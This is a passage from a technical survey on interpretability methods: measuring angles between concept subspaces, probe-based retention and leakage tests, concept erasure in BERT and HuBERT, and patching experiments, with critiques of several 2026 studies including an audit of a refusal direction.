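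Noise can also create overlap if two estimates share it. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation for one set of neutral texts from the averages for legal texts and formal texts. With equal group sizes, noise alone would give the two differences a cosine of about 0.5. In a balanced factorial design, the same texts contribute to both directions, but the shared noise cancels. If the labels have a positive correlation ρ, joint regression gives the noise in the two estimates a correlation of −ρ, which lowers the cosine between the directions.

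### Angles under different inner products

An inner product can be written as xᵀMy, where M is a matrix that sets the weight of each coordinate and each pair of coordinates. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and whitening uses the inverse of the full covariance matrix. For the running example, these choices give very different angles between domain and register:

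| Inner product | Angle |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 45° |
| Standardised coordinates, no noise | 66° |
| Whitened, noise of variance 1 in each coordinate | 73° |
| Whitened, no noise | 90° |

The result in the last row is expected. In a balanced design without noise, the covariance matrix contains only the factors' effects, and whitening with it makes these effects orthogonal if none is a linear combination of the others. The whitened angle therefore approaches 90 degrees as the noise decreases, even if the directions stay the same. Whitening with the residual covariance avoids this and gives 45 degrees again in the example.

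Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. They estimate it from the covariance of the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. In final-layer activations, a direction is longer under this inner product the more it changes the relative scores of possible next tokens. Two directions that overlap in the raw activations can therefore be orthogonal in their effects on the output. The case for using this inner product is weaker at earlier layers, because the remaining layers transform the activation before it reaches the output vectors.

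Only an angle of zero is the same under every inner product. For any other angle, researchers should report which inner product they used. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds for both raw and standardised activations.

The cosine also depends on which vectors are compared. In the running example, the reading vectors for domain and register are (1, −1, 0)/2 and (0, 1, 0). Their cosine is −0.71, although the encoding directions have a cosine of +0.71.

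### Shared subspaces for months, weekdays and hours

Researchers sometimes hope to find that subspaces overlap. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition with how it answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" For each task, they looked for three subspaces at the last token, one for the starting value, one for the number to add and one for the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that replacing the part of an activation inside it changes the model's answer in the predicted way.

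They trained the subspaces for each task separately, then computed the principal angles between subspaces for the same variable in different tasks. They averaged the cosines of these angles and compared them with those of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, for which the average cosine should be about 0.05. Across tasks, the answer subspaces overlapped far more than the random pairs around layers 16 to 20. The subspaces for the starting value and for the number to add also overlapped across tasks more than expected by chance just before layer 18, where the model combines the two values. The results suggest that the model uses one addition mechanism for all four tasks.

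The random baseline is probably too lenient here. Feucht and colleagues initialized each subspace within the leading principal components, which explained at least 90% of the variance. If these components are similar across tasks, even untrained subspaces would overlap more than random ones in 4,096 dimensions. The increase around layer 18 is harder to explain by initialization, because the procedure was the same at every layer. Feucht and colleagues also transferred sums from one task to another by intervention, which is stronger evidence than the angles.

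### Which factor explains the scores

The angle between two directions is a single number, so it can't show whether one is much more contaminated than the other. We can check this by projecting every text onto one direction at a time, which gives each text a single score, and running an analysis of variance on the scores. Eta squared is the share of the scores' variance that a factor explains.

Projecting the running example onto the domain axis, (1, 0, 0), gives each text the score 2d + r. In the balanced design, d contributes a variance of 4 and r a variance of 1, so domain explains 80% and register 20%. The same calculation for the other directions gives:

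| Direction | Domain | Register | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, encoding direction | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Register, encoding direction | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape, encoding direction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Domain, reading vector | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Domain affects the register scores as much as register itself does, because domain shifts the activations farther. The 45-degree angle alone would not show this.

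There are two common versions of eta squared. The plain version divides a factor's sum of squares by the total sum of squares, so in a balanced design the values for all effects and the residual add up to 1. The partial version divides the factor's sum of squares by itself plus the residual sum of squares. If we add noise of variance 1 to the scores on the domain axis, the plain values are 0.67 for domain and 0.17 for register, but the partial values are 0.80 and 0.50. Partial values don't add up to 1, and their ratio understates how much stronger one factor is. Neither version shows the sign of an effect.

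The method works for any score or vector. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies it to whole word vectors from the text encoder T5 and tests each factor by shuffling that factor's labels. In its example, the labels together explained 75% of the variance.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used partial eta squared to study what a model's stated confidence measures. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence before deciding whether to give or withhold each answer. On the rating scale with verbal labels, the decision had a partial eta squared of 0.11 to 0.48, while the correctness of the answer had only 0.00 to 0.05. An audit is easier to interpret when the researcher controls the factors, but here nobody assigned either one, and the models withheld wrong answers more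 often than correct ones. Kumaran also points out that the decision would explain much of the variance if the models simply withheld answers whenever their confidence fell below a threshold.

### An audit of a refusal direction

A 2026 forum post describes such a controlled audit. The forum's moderators rejected the post, so its results have had less scrutiny than a published paper's. The author computed the differences in activations between 15 pairs of refusal and compliance phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and used the first principal component of these differences as a refusal direction. The author then projected 20 quadruplets of sentences onto this direction in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each quadruplet crosses register (imperative or declarative) with content (harmful or neutral). For example, "Write a tutorial on how to make a candle" is imperative and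 neutral.

The mean partial eta squared was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. If we take these averages at face value, register's sum of squares was nearly 20 times content's. The neutral version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the quadruplets. So on these sentences, the direction mainly separated the two sentence types and didn't measure harmfulness.

It is less clear that the direction measures register. The declarative counterpart of the candle request begins "Candles are wax objects" and describes what people can make them from. Besides grammatical mood, the two sentences differ in length, the position of the word "candle" and whether they mention a tutorial. The score uses activations averaged over all tokens, so each of these differences could affect it. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) found a similar problem when it tried to separate content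 from style in 20,000 news headlines. The learned style representation mostly captured grammatical structure, because that was mainly what the training pairs for style shared.

In a follow-up, the author tried to build a direction for content by taking the first principal component of the differences between harmful and neutral requests in the 20 imperative pairs. For this direction, the partial eta squared was still 0.613 for register and only 0.006 for content. The author concludes that register dominates the representation space even for a direction designed to capture content.

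PCA may explain this result. The difference for pair i is c + eᵢ, where c is the shift from neutral to harmful content that all pairs share and eᵢ is specific to the pair. PCA normally subtracts the average difference first, which removes c. The first component then captures how the difference between a bomb and a candle deviates from, say, that between ransomware and a screensaver. If the eᵢ are orthogonal and equally long, centred PCA gives a direction on which the content effect in these 20 pairs is exactly zero. Without centring, the first component would be the average difference. The objection therefore applies only if the code centres the differences, and the same question arises for the original refusal direction.

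The high value for register may also not be specific to the chosen direction. If the two sentence types differ strongly in their activations, register could explain much of the variance along most directions. Running the same audit on random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations would test this. A better content direction would be the average of the 20 differences, tested on new quadruplets.

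### Domain, register and layout in published studies

Published measurements cover parts of the running example rather than all three factors at once. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, comes closest for domain and register. The study compares three contrasts in Qwen2.5-14B: persona (a reckless or a careful speaker), style (such as formal or casual) and topic. The model read the same response after two contrasting system prompts, and the differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each contrast in each of four domains, including code and sports. Nadaf also combined the domains into an eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The overlap is the average squared cosine:

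| Subspaces compared | Overlap | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Style in different domains | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Persona in different domains | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

The style subspaces were about 25 degrees apart across domains, which suggests that the register effect depends little on domain. Persona is mostly separate from style and topic, but not orthogonal to either. The random subspaces come from all 5,120 dimensions, so the overlap between cores might stand out less against a covariance-matched baseline. Similar wording in the system prompts could also explain some of the agreement across domains.

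*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides evidence on register and format. It estimated directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in several prompt formats, and found that directions for register rotate when the format changes, while those for content and emotion stay nearly fixed. Ten principal components accounted for 71 to 75% of the change, so the rotation was systematic. Formality was still stable, with agreement scores between formats of 0.968 to 0.982. Verbosity changed more, with scores of 0.894 to 0.933. These formats are different ways of presenting a prompt, so the result may not carry over to prose and lists.

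Topic directions are also fairly stable across languages, with a cosine of about 0.8 in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025).

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) used LDA directions to measure the overlap between grammatical tense and aspect. The mean cosine was 0.045 in Llama-8B and 0.118 in Qwen-7B, and the paper concludes that the subspaces are largely independent. Both values are higher than is typical for random directions in the full space, but they could be typical for random directions if the activations fill only 50 or 100 dimensions. If the mean was taken over signed cosines, positive and negative values may also have cancelled. Because LDA estimates reading vectors, the result doesn't show that the encoding directions are nearly orthogonal.

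*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measures overlap differently, by dividing the number of sparse autoencoder vectors active for both of two texts by the number active for either. Its 300 sentences appear in English, Russian and two scripts of Serbian, each with a paraphrase. In Gemma-3-27B, the ratio averaged 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for a paraphrase and 0.50 for a change of language. When all three changed but the meaning stayed the same, it was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. These figures show how much of the representation stays the same after each change, but they don't give the angle between the directions for script and meaning.

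## Testing what each subspace contains

Two concept subspaces can be at right angles even though one of them misses part of its concept and the other contains information about both concepts. To see how, we can add a fourth coordinate to the running example that also depends on domain:

h = d(2, 0, 0, 1) + r(1, 1, 0, 0) + s(0, 0, 1, 0)

Suppose a probe reads domain from the fourth coordinate alone, so the estimated domain subspace is the line along (0, 0, 0, 1). This line is at 90 degrees to the register subspace, which is the line along (1, 1, 0, 0). But a probe can still read domain perfectly from the first two coordinates after we delete the fourth. The register subspace also contains information about domain. The dot product of an activation with (1, 1, 0, 0) is 2d + 2r, which is 4 for formal medical texts, −4 for casual legal ones and 0 for the rest. A probe can guess the domain of 75%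 of texts correctly from this score.

Garg and colleagues prove that even a single concept's encoding direction and reading vector can be almost orthogonal, unless both vectors have lengths near 1. Measuring angles therefore can't replace directly testing what can be read from each subspace.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues split each activation into a part inside the concept subspace and a part outside it, and train linear probes on both parts. This gives four measures:

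- Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the concept on the inside part.
- Leakage is the accuracy of a probe for the concept on the outside part.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe for another concept on the inside part.
- Interference is the error rate of a probe for another concept on the outside part, which shows the damage from deleting the subspace.

Two baselines set the limits: a probe on the full activation, and a guess that always names the most common level.

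| Measure | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy on the full activation | accuracy of the constant guess |
| Leakage | accuracy of the constant guess | accuracy on the full activation |
| Purity | error of the constant guess | error on the full activation |
| Interference | error on the full activation | error of the constant guess |

The results depend on the projection as well as the subspace. In the original three-coordinate example, with domain and register as the two concepts, linear probes give:

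| Subspace and projection | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, orthogonal | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Register, orthogonal | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Register, oblique | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best case | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last two register rows use the same line, (1, 1, 0). An orthogonal projection onto it gives 2d + 2r, which mixes the two concepts. The oblique projection uses the reading vector (0, 1, 0) to determine how much to remove, so the inside part contains only register.

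No single measure is enough to test what a subspace contains. A subspace that contains nothing scores perfectly on purity and interference but as badly as possible on retention and leakage.

### Three separate sets of data

The procedure of Naowarat and colleagues uses three sets of data:

1. Estimate the subspace from the first set.
2. Split the activations of the second set into inside and outside parts, and train new probes on each part.
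3. Test these probes on the third set.

Earlier studies of concept erasure often used the same data to fit the subspace and to train the probes, and LEACE is certain to show no leakage in that case. With separate sets, researchers can test both the subspace and the probes on new data.

A researcher who also uses the results to choose a layer or number of dimensions needs a fourth set. The 50 items in the running example are too few for this, because 10 items provide only 80 texts for training a probe.

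### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first applied the measures to short biographies labeled with two genders and 28 professions, using one BERT activation per biography. They compared five estimators with random subspaces. Four of the estimators appeared in the section on matrix decomposition, and the fifth uses the weights of a logistic regression probe. All values are percentages. The best value for retention is the worst for leakage, and vice versa, and the same is true of purity and interference. The first two columns of results describe the inside part, and the last two the outside part.

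| Subspace | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, random | 60.3 | 70.0 | 99.1 | 25.3 |
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LDA | 99.3 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, level means | 99.2 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gender, label covariance | 99.1 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender, best case | 99.1 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 25.3 |
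| Profession, random | 53.4 | 4.6 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 13.5 | 63.8 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LDA | 76.0 | 26.6 | 63.0 | 0.8 |
| Profession, level means | 72.2 | 0.8 | 29.8 | 14.8 |
| Profession, label covariance | 72.0 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 15.2 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| Profession, best case | 74.7 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 |

BERT's information about gender is redundant, so deleting the logistic regression subspace leaves gender almost perfectly readable, even though that subspace retains the information as well as the LEACE subspace does.

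LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity because its reading vectors, which determine how much to delete, span the LDA subspace, so the same information is readable inside the subspace. LEACE also deletes the same directions as the label covariance, which leaves the same information outside, so these two methods match on leakage and interference.

Deleting the LEACE gender subspace lowers accuracy for profession only slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%, while deleting the profession subspace lowers accuracy for gender from 99.1% to 84.9%. One reason for the difference is the number of dimensions. A single gender direction is unlikely to distinguish 28 professions or to overlap much with the directions that do, but a subspace for 28 professions has more dimensions and can overlap more with the gender direction. Profession and gender are also correlated in the biographies, so even a perfect profession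 subspace would contain some information about gender.

They repeated the analysis on five copies of BERT fine-tuned to predict profession. Even a random subspace predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full activation, so retention alone would have made the random subspace look ideal. Leakage from the LEACE gender subspace was also higher than before, at 68.5%.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

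The second test used HuBERT, a speech model, to compare phones (speech sounds) with speaker identity. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from five hours of LibriSpeech recordings by 40 speakers. They then trained the probes on 240 minutes by 40 other speakers and tested them on another 100 minutes by these new speakers. The 39 phones were the same throughout. These are the percentages for layer 11:

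| Subspace | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, random | 57.9 | 92.5 | 87.6 | 22.5 |
| Phones, logistic regression | 87.0 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 22.6 |
| Phones, LDA | 82.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 22.0 |
| Phones, level means | 76.6 | 94.6 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Phones, label covariance | 76.6 | 94.8 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Phones, LEACE | 82.6 | 94.3 | 29.6 | 21.2 |
| Phones, best case | 87.8 | 97.3 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
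| Speakers, random | 7.5 | 42.3 | 77.4 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, logistic regression | 47.3 | 73.8 | 63.0 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, LDA | 48.8 | 88.3 | 63.6 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, level means | 18.1 | 38.7 | 54.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, label covariance | 18.0 | 39.4 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, LEACE | 48.9 | 88.3 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, best case | 79.9 | 92.2 | 2.7 | 12.2 |

LEACE does best overall, but its phone leakage on new data is 29.6%, far above the 7.8% from always guessing the same phone. No estimator's subspace contains the speaker concept well. Earlier layers retain more speaker information but also leak more.

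When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the recordings that trained the probes, it came close to the best case on all measures. The subspace therefore seems to fit the particular speakers. Using 1,172 speakers helped somewhat, and adding dimensions helped more, at a cost:

| Speakers | Dimensions | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 88.3 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
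| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 30.2 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

A speaker subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions contains enough information to classify phones with 70% accuracy. Deleting this subspace still leaves 83% accuracy for phones, so phone information is redundant too, and low interference doesn't imply high purity.

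### When a concept has one subspace

These results undermine the claim that a subspace with high retention is "the" subspace for a concept. A different subspace that retains the concept equally well may have a different angle with another concept's subspace, or a different arrangement of levels within it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) more modestly calls the subspaces it derives from probe weights "operational definitions of concepts".

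For a given dataset, the smallest subspace whose removal leaves no linear leakage is unique. It is the span of the differences between the level means, because the projection must delete every one of them. In the four-coordinate example, it is the line along (2, 0, 0, 1), which covers both copies of domain. Reading vectors are not unique in this way, since (1, −1, 0, 0)/2 and (0, 0, 0, 1) are orthogonal and both recover domain exactly. The uniqueness of the subspace holds only for linear leakage in that dataset, and the subspace may still contain other concepts.

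High retention also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. The probe may have learned it instead. To address this, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) discusses training on random labels as a control, and it limits the probe's parameters by reducing the activations to fewer dimensions. These checks can miss information that comes directly from the input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers recovered remainders of whole numbers from an untrained Pythia-160M, a small language model, well above chance, while classifiers with random labels scored at chance on every representation tested. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful further check.

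### Class imbalance

Probe accuracy can hide leakage when a concept's levels have unequal numbers of texts. Suppose that after deletion, legal and medical texts still differ by one standard deviation along some direction, with normally distributed noise. With equal numbers of each, the best probe labels 69% of texts correctly. If 90% of the texts are legal, the best probe labels 90.1% correctly, but always guessing law gives 90%.

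The researcher should use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each level, and also give the levels equal weight when training the probe. Without equal weights, the probe in the second case labels nearly every text as legal, so its balanced accuracy is only 52%.

Raw percentages are hard to compare when concepts are imbalanced or have different numbers of levels. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead measure how much a probe reduces the prediction loss compared with the best constant prediction. They define interference as the share of this improvement that disappears when another concept is deleted. If improvement is measured in accuracy rather than loss, deleting profession in BERT removes 31% of the gender probe's improvement, and deleting gender removes 3% of the profession probe's.

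### Linear and nonlinear probes

In the running example, projecting activations onto the domain axis gives 3 and −1 for formal texts, and 1 and −3 for casual ones. A linear probe has a single threshold, so it can identify the register of at most 75% of texts. A nonlinear probe can use several thresholds and identify the register of every text, so purity falls from 25% to zero.

Nonlinear probes can also recover concepts after LEACE. LEACE makes the level means equal, but the spread of activations may still differ between levels. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes such differences in one step, then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits the activations to weaken the signal it finds. Retraining matters because an edit may remove only the signal that was easiest to find.

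Different nonlinear probes can recover an erased concept with different accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its own erasure method with three kinds of probe. On one dataset, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, the probes scored 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%. The highest score is the most relevant, because it shows that at least that much information remains. A low score from one linear probe can't establish complete removal.

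After deletion, researchers can also choose whether to train new probes or reuse old ones. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reuse probes trained on unmodified activations. They argue that the test should measure what the existing model can use, not what someone could train it to use. They tested interventions on whether BERT represents a subject as singular or plural. A completeness score of 1 means that the old probe assigns equal probability to both values. Two linear erasure methods scored only 0.33 and 0.30 in the final layer, perhaps partly because the probes weren't trained on activations that have no grammatical number. New probes avoid this problem, but they may recover information in a form that the model's later layers don't use.

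### Correlated labels

A probe trained on all texts can miss leakage when concepts are correlated. In the confounded dataset, 75% of formal texts and 25% of casual texts were medical. Without noise, LEACE subtracts d(2.5, 0.5, 0) from each activation, which leaves

(r − d/2)(1, 1, 0) + s(0, 0, 1)

This remainder has no covariance with domain, so a logistic regression on all texts cannot predict domain from it. But among formal texts, r − d/2 is 0.5 for medicine and 1.5 for law, so a probe can separate the domains perfectly. In the balanced design, LEACE removes exactly the domain effect, so this problem does not occur.

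*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found such leakage in embeddings from several models. It measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, two standard checks detected no leakage on one dataset, but the AUROC was 0.771 with another label held fixed. On a second dataset it was 0.860 to 0.900.

The opposite error is also possible, because even a perfect deletion of domain would leave register, from which a probe could guess the domain of 75% of the confounded texts. Running the probes separately at each level of the other factor, or on a balanced sample, avoids both errors. Canby and colleagues balanced the data for their probes.

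*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* recognised the second error in 2023. In its example, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the direction for number leaves the identity of the verb, which still gives the number away. The paper therefore pairs the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, which makes the two parts independent, and measures information with the model's own next-word probabilities instead of a separate probe. Its four criteria are the forerunners of the probe measures:

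| Criterion in 2023 | Requirement | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | the subspace holds all information about the concept | retention |
| Erasure | the rest holds none | leakage |
| Containment | the subspace holds nothing else | purity |
| Stability | the rest keeps all other information | interference |

A one-dimensional LEACE subspace contained much of the information about grammatical number in English, and deleting the subspace left other information mostly unchanged.

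### Unseen levels and combinations

The easiest test uses new texts with familiar labels. The HuBERT speakers show that a subspace can fail on new levels of a factor, and concepts in text can behave similarly. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), an average of 55.9% of probes trained on one grammaticality dataset generalised to others, compared with 11.2% for datasets that contrast sentences in ways unrelated to grammar. The probes thus captured something fairly specific to grammaticality, but many were limited to the phenomena in their training data.

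A different test uses familiar levels but holds out some combinations of them. Suppose we train a domain probe on the casual texts of the running example, using the difference of means. The probe uses only the first coordinate, which is 1 for medicine and −3 for law, and places its threshold halfway between them, at −1. The formal legal texts lie exactly at −1, so any noise would cause the probe to misclassify about half of them. The effects in this example are purely additive, so a failure on new combinations doesn't prove an interaction. The probe can also fail because the encoding directions overlap and the other factor didn't vary in the training data.

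*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested generalisation in Llama and Qwen models. The models saw a series of made-up words, chose "left" or "right" for each and received a reward for correct choices. A hidden change of context occasionally reversed all the correct choices. Each activation belonged to one of eight combinations of context, response and reward. A linear decoder's accuracy at identifying the context, averaged over layers, was 75.0%, but only 59.1% on combinations absent from its training data. Fine-tuning the models on the task raised these figures to 86.9% and 66.6%, so the context became much easier to decode but was still harder to decode in new combinations.

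Generalising to new words was easier. In sessions where the models adapted quickly to the change, accuracy for context was 86.2% on familiar words and 85.0% on new ones. Researchers who claim generalisation should therefore state which factor was new.

### Evidence from generative language models

BERT is a masked language model and HuBERT encodes speech, so neither generates text from left to right as current chat models do. The results for the five estimators may not carry over to such models.

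Avitan and colleagues ran the closest comparable test, erasing three concepts from the activations of 13 language models. They measured leakage with nonlinear probes and checked how well control concepts survived, which is similar to measuring interference. Adding their method after LEACE consistently reduced leakage, so LEACE must have left some nonlinear information about the concepts. But they did not measure retention or purity, so we can't tell from their results whether the deleted parts contained all of each concept, or whether they also contained anything else.

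## Testing subspaces by intervening on the model

A probe can show that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. In the four-coordinate version of the running example, a probe can read domain from the first two coordinates or from the fourth. If later layers read domain only from the fourth, changing the first two would not make the model's output more medical. To find out which information the model uses, researchers change the part of an activation inside a subspace while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

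### Patching and ablation

Patching uses two texts, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation at one layer and token position. In a second run, on the base, the researcher replaces the activation at the same place with

patched = base + P(source − base)

Here P is the orthogonal projection onto the concept subspace, and P = BBᵀ if the columns of B are an orthonormal basis of that subspace. The patched activation matches the source activation inside the subspace and the base activation in its orthogonal complement. The remaining layers compute the output from the patched activation.

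Ablation deletes the part inside the subspace:

ablated = h − Ph

Ablating a subspace by replacing each activation h with h − Ph, where P projects onto the subspace, removes the average activation along those directions as well as the differences between texts. If activations average 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, ablation moves a typical activation by 10 standard deviations. Using h − P(h − m) instead, where m is the mean activation, removes the differences along those directions but keeps the average.

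A drop in performance after ablation shows that the model uses something in the subspace, but not what it uses. Patching is more informative because the researcher can predict a specific new output.

### A complete test

In the running example, a test of the domain subspace could go as follows:

1. Choose a base and a source from held-out items that differ in all three factors, such as casual legal prose and a formal medical list.
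2. Write down the prediction. If the subspace contains domain and nothing else, the model should continue the base as casual medical prose.
3. Patch the domain subspace, let the model continue the text, and have raters label the domain, register and shape of each continuation without knowing the prediction.
4. Report separately how often the domain changed and how often register and shape stayed the same.
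5. Repeat with sources that have the same domain as the base, where patching should change nothing.

The last step can reveal overlap that the others miss. Suppose we patch the register subspace, the line along (1, 1, 0), from casual medical prose, (1, −1, −1), into casual legal prose, (−3, −1, −1). Both texts are casual, so the patch should have no effect. But the difference between them is (4, 0, 0), and its projection onto the line is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (−1, 1, −1), which is the activation for formal legal prose.

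The results also need controls:

| Patched part | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | the largest effect to expect at this layer and position |
| Complement, using I − P | whether the rest of the activation also carries the concept |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | whether any subspace of that size has the effect |
| Variance-matched subspace | whether any equally large change has the effect |
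| Subspace of another concept | whether the effect is specific to this concept |

A random subspace alone is a weak control. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average 0.24% of the variance, so patching them hardly changes the activation. A variance-matched control uses directions along which the source and base activations differ about as much as they do in the concept subspace.

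### Eighteen reasoning concepts in six forms

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su claim that language models represent reasoning in a subspace that doesn't depend on surface form, and that this subspace has a causal role. Their 324 texts express 18 concepts, such as modus ponens, set intersection and mental rotation, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They tested five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, none tuned to follow instructions.

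At each layer, Yuan and Su applied PCA to the 18 concept means and kept the first 10 directions, which contained 85 to 87% of the variance between the means. To measure similarity, they correlated the distance between two texts' activations with whether the texts share a concept, and did the same for form. They also trained probes to identify the concept in one form and tested them on another, where guessing gives 5.6%. The ranges cover the five models:

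| Measure | Full activation | Concept subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with concept | 0.10–0.20 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Correlation with form | 0.43–0.53 | 0.01–0.12 |
| Probe accuracy on another form | 33–60% | 53–72% |

Some of this improvement follows from the method. The test used the same texts as the concept means, so the subspace also fits peculiarities of those texts. Each mean also gives all six forms equal weight, which cancels the average effect of form.

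In a fairer test, Yuan and Su estimated the subspace without 3, 6 or 9 of the concepts and evaluated it on those held-out concepts. Probe accuracy was 38 to 45% with three concepts held out and 29 to 36% with nine. They compare these figures with 5.6%, the chance level for 18 concepts. But if the probes had to choose only among the held-out concepts, chance would be 33% for three and 11% for nine, and the result for three would be only slightly better than guessing.

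The correlation with concept was 0.39 to 0.42 for three held-out concepts, higher than for the concepts that defined the subspace. This is probably because with only three concepts, about a third of the text pairs share a concept, compared with 5% among all 18. A more even split between pairs that share a concept and pairs that don't tends to raise the correlation.

For the causal test, Yuan and Su patched the last token's activation from one form of a concept into another form of the same concept. They measured how many of the model's 10 most likely next tokens stayed the same:

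| Model | Concept subspace | 95% interval | First 10 principal components | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90.4% | 82–89% | 64.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.2% | 87–90% | 59.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 87–90% | 63.2% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.5% | 91–94% | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 89–92% | 64.1% | 46.5% |

Patching 10 random directions preserved about 99%. Yuan and Su explain that random directions carry almost no information, while the concept subspace carries information compatible across forms. To support this, they ablated subspaces and measured the change in the predicted probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.05 to 0.43 after ablating the concept subspace and 0.70 to 2.02 after ablating a five-dimensional form subspace.

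The patching results don't show that patching the subspace transfers a concept. The source and the base share a concept, so the ideal outcome is no change, and an intervention that did nothing would score 100%. Averaging over forms also selects directions along which the forms of a concept differ little, so patching them should have little effect. Ablation is better evidence that the model uses these directions, but the formula also removes the average activation along them, and there is no ablation of random or variance-matched directions for comparison.

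The confidence intervals are also wrong or mislabelled, because every estimate in the table lies above its interval. The value for Mistral-7B, 95.5%, appears elsewhere in the paper as the result for the best layer when patching from English to mathematics. The estimates may therefore come from favourable cases, while the intervals may cover more layers or pairs of forms.

A swap between different concepts would be stronger evidence. Suppose the base is a Python expression for the intersection of {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, and the source is an English sentence about the difference between the same two sets. If the subspace represents the operation independently of form, patching it should change the model's answer from {2, 3} to {1}, still in Python syntax. This test would require new texts, because the existing ones state their conclusions, so the model doesn't have to work them out.

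### Swaps between tasks

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports swaps in which the correct output does change. In-context learning means that a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt for Llama-3-8B contains 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country and capital, followed by a new query. A corrupted version keeps the format but removes the consistent relation, for example by shuffling the answers.

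Patching the whole activation at the query token had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 and a large effect after layer 21. Tang and colleagues therefore estimated the subspace at layer 30 of 32, using the SVD of the label covariance. Enough directions to capture 98% of the squared singular values gave a subspace of 73 dimensions. They patched from clean prompts into corrupted ones and calculated

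recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

Accuracy was 40.0% for corrupted prompts and 66.0% for clean ones. Patching the subspace raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the gap. The experiment was repeated with Qwen2.5-7B and with a translation task, in which Llama had to infer from the examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish.

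| Model and task | Dimensions | Whole activation | Concept subspace | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, relations | 73 of 4,096 | 98.1% | 78.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, relations | 45 of 3,584 | 100.0% | 83.7% | −47% |
| Llama, translation | 92 of 4,096 | 72.0% | 40.5% | 1.0% |
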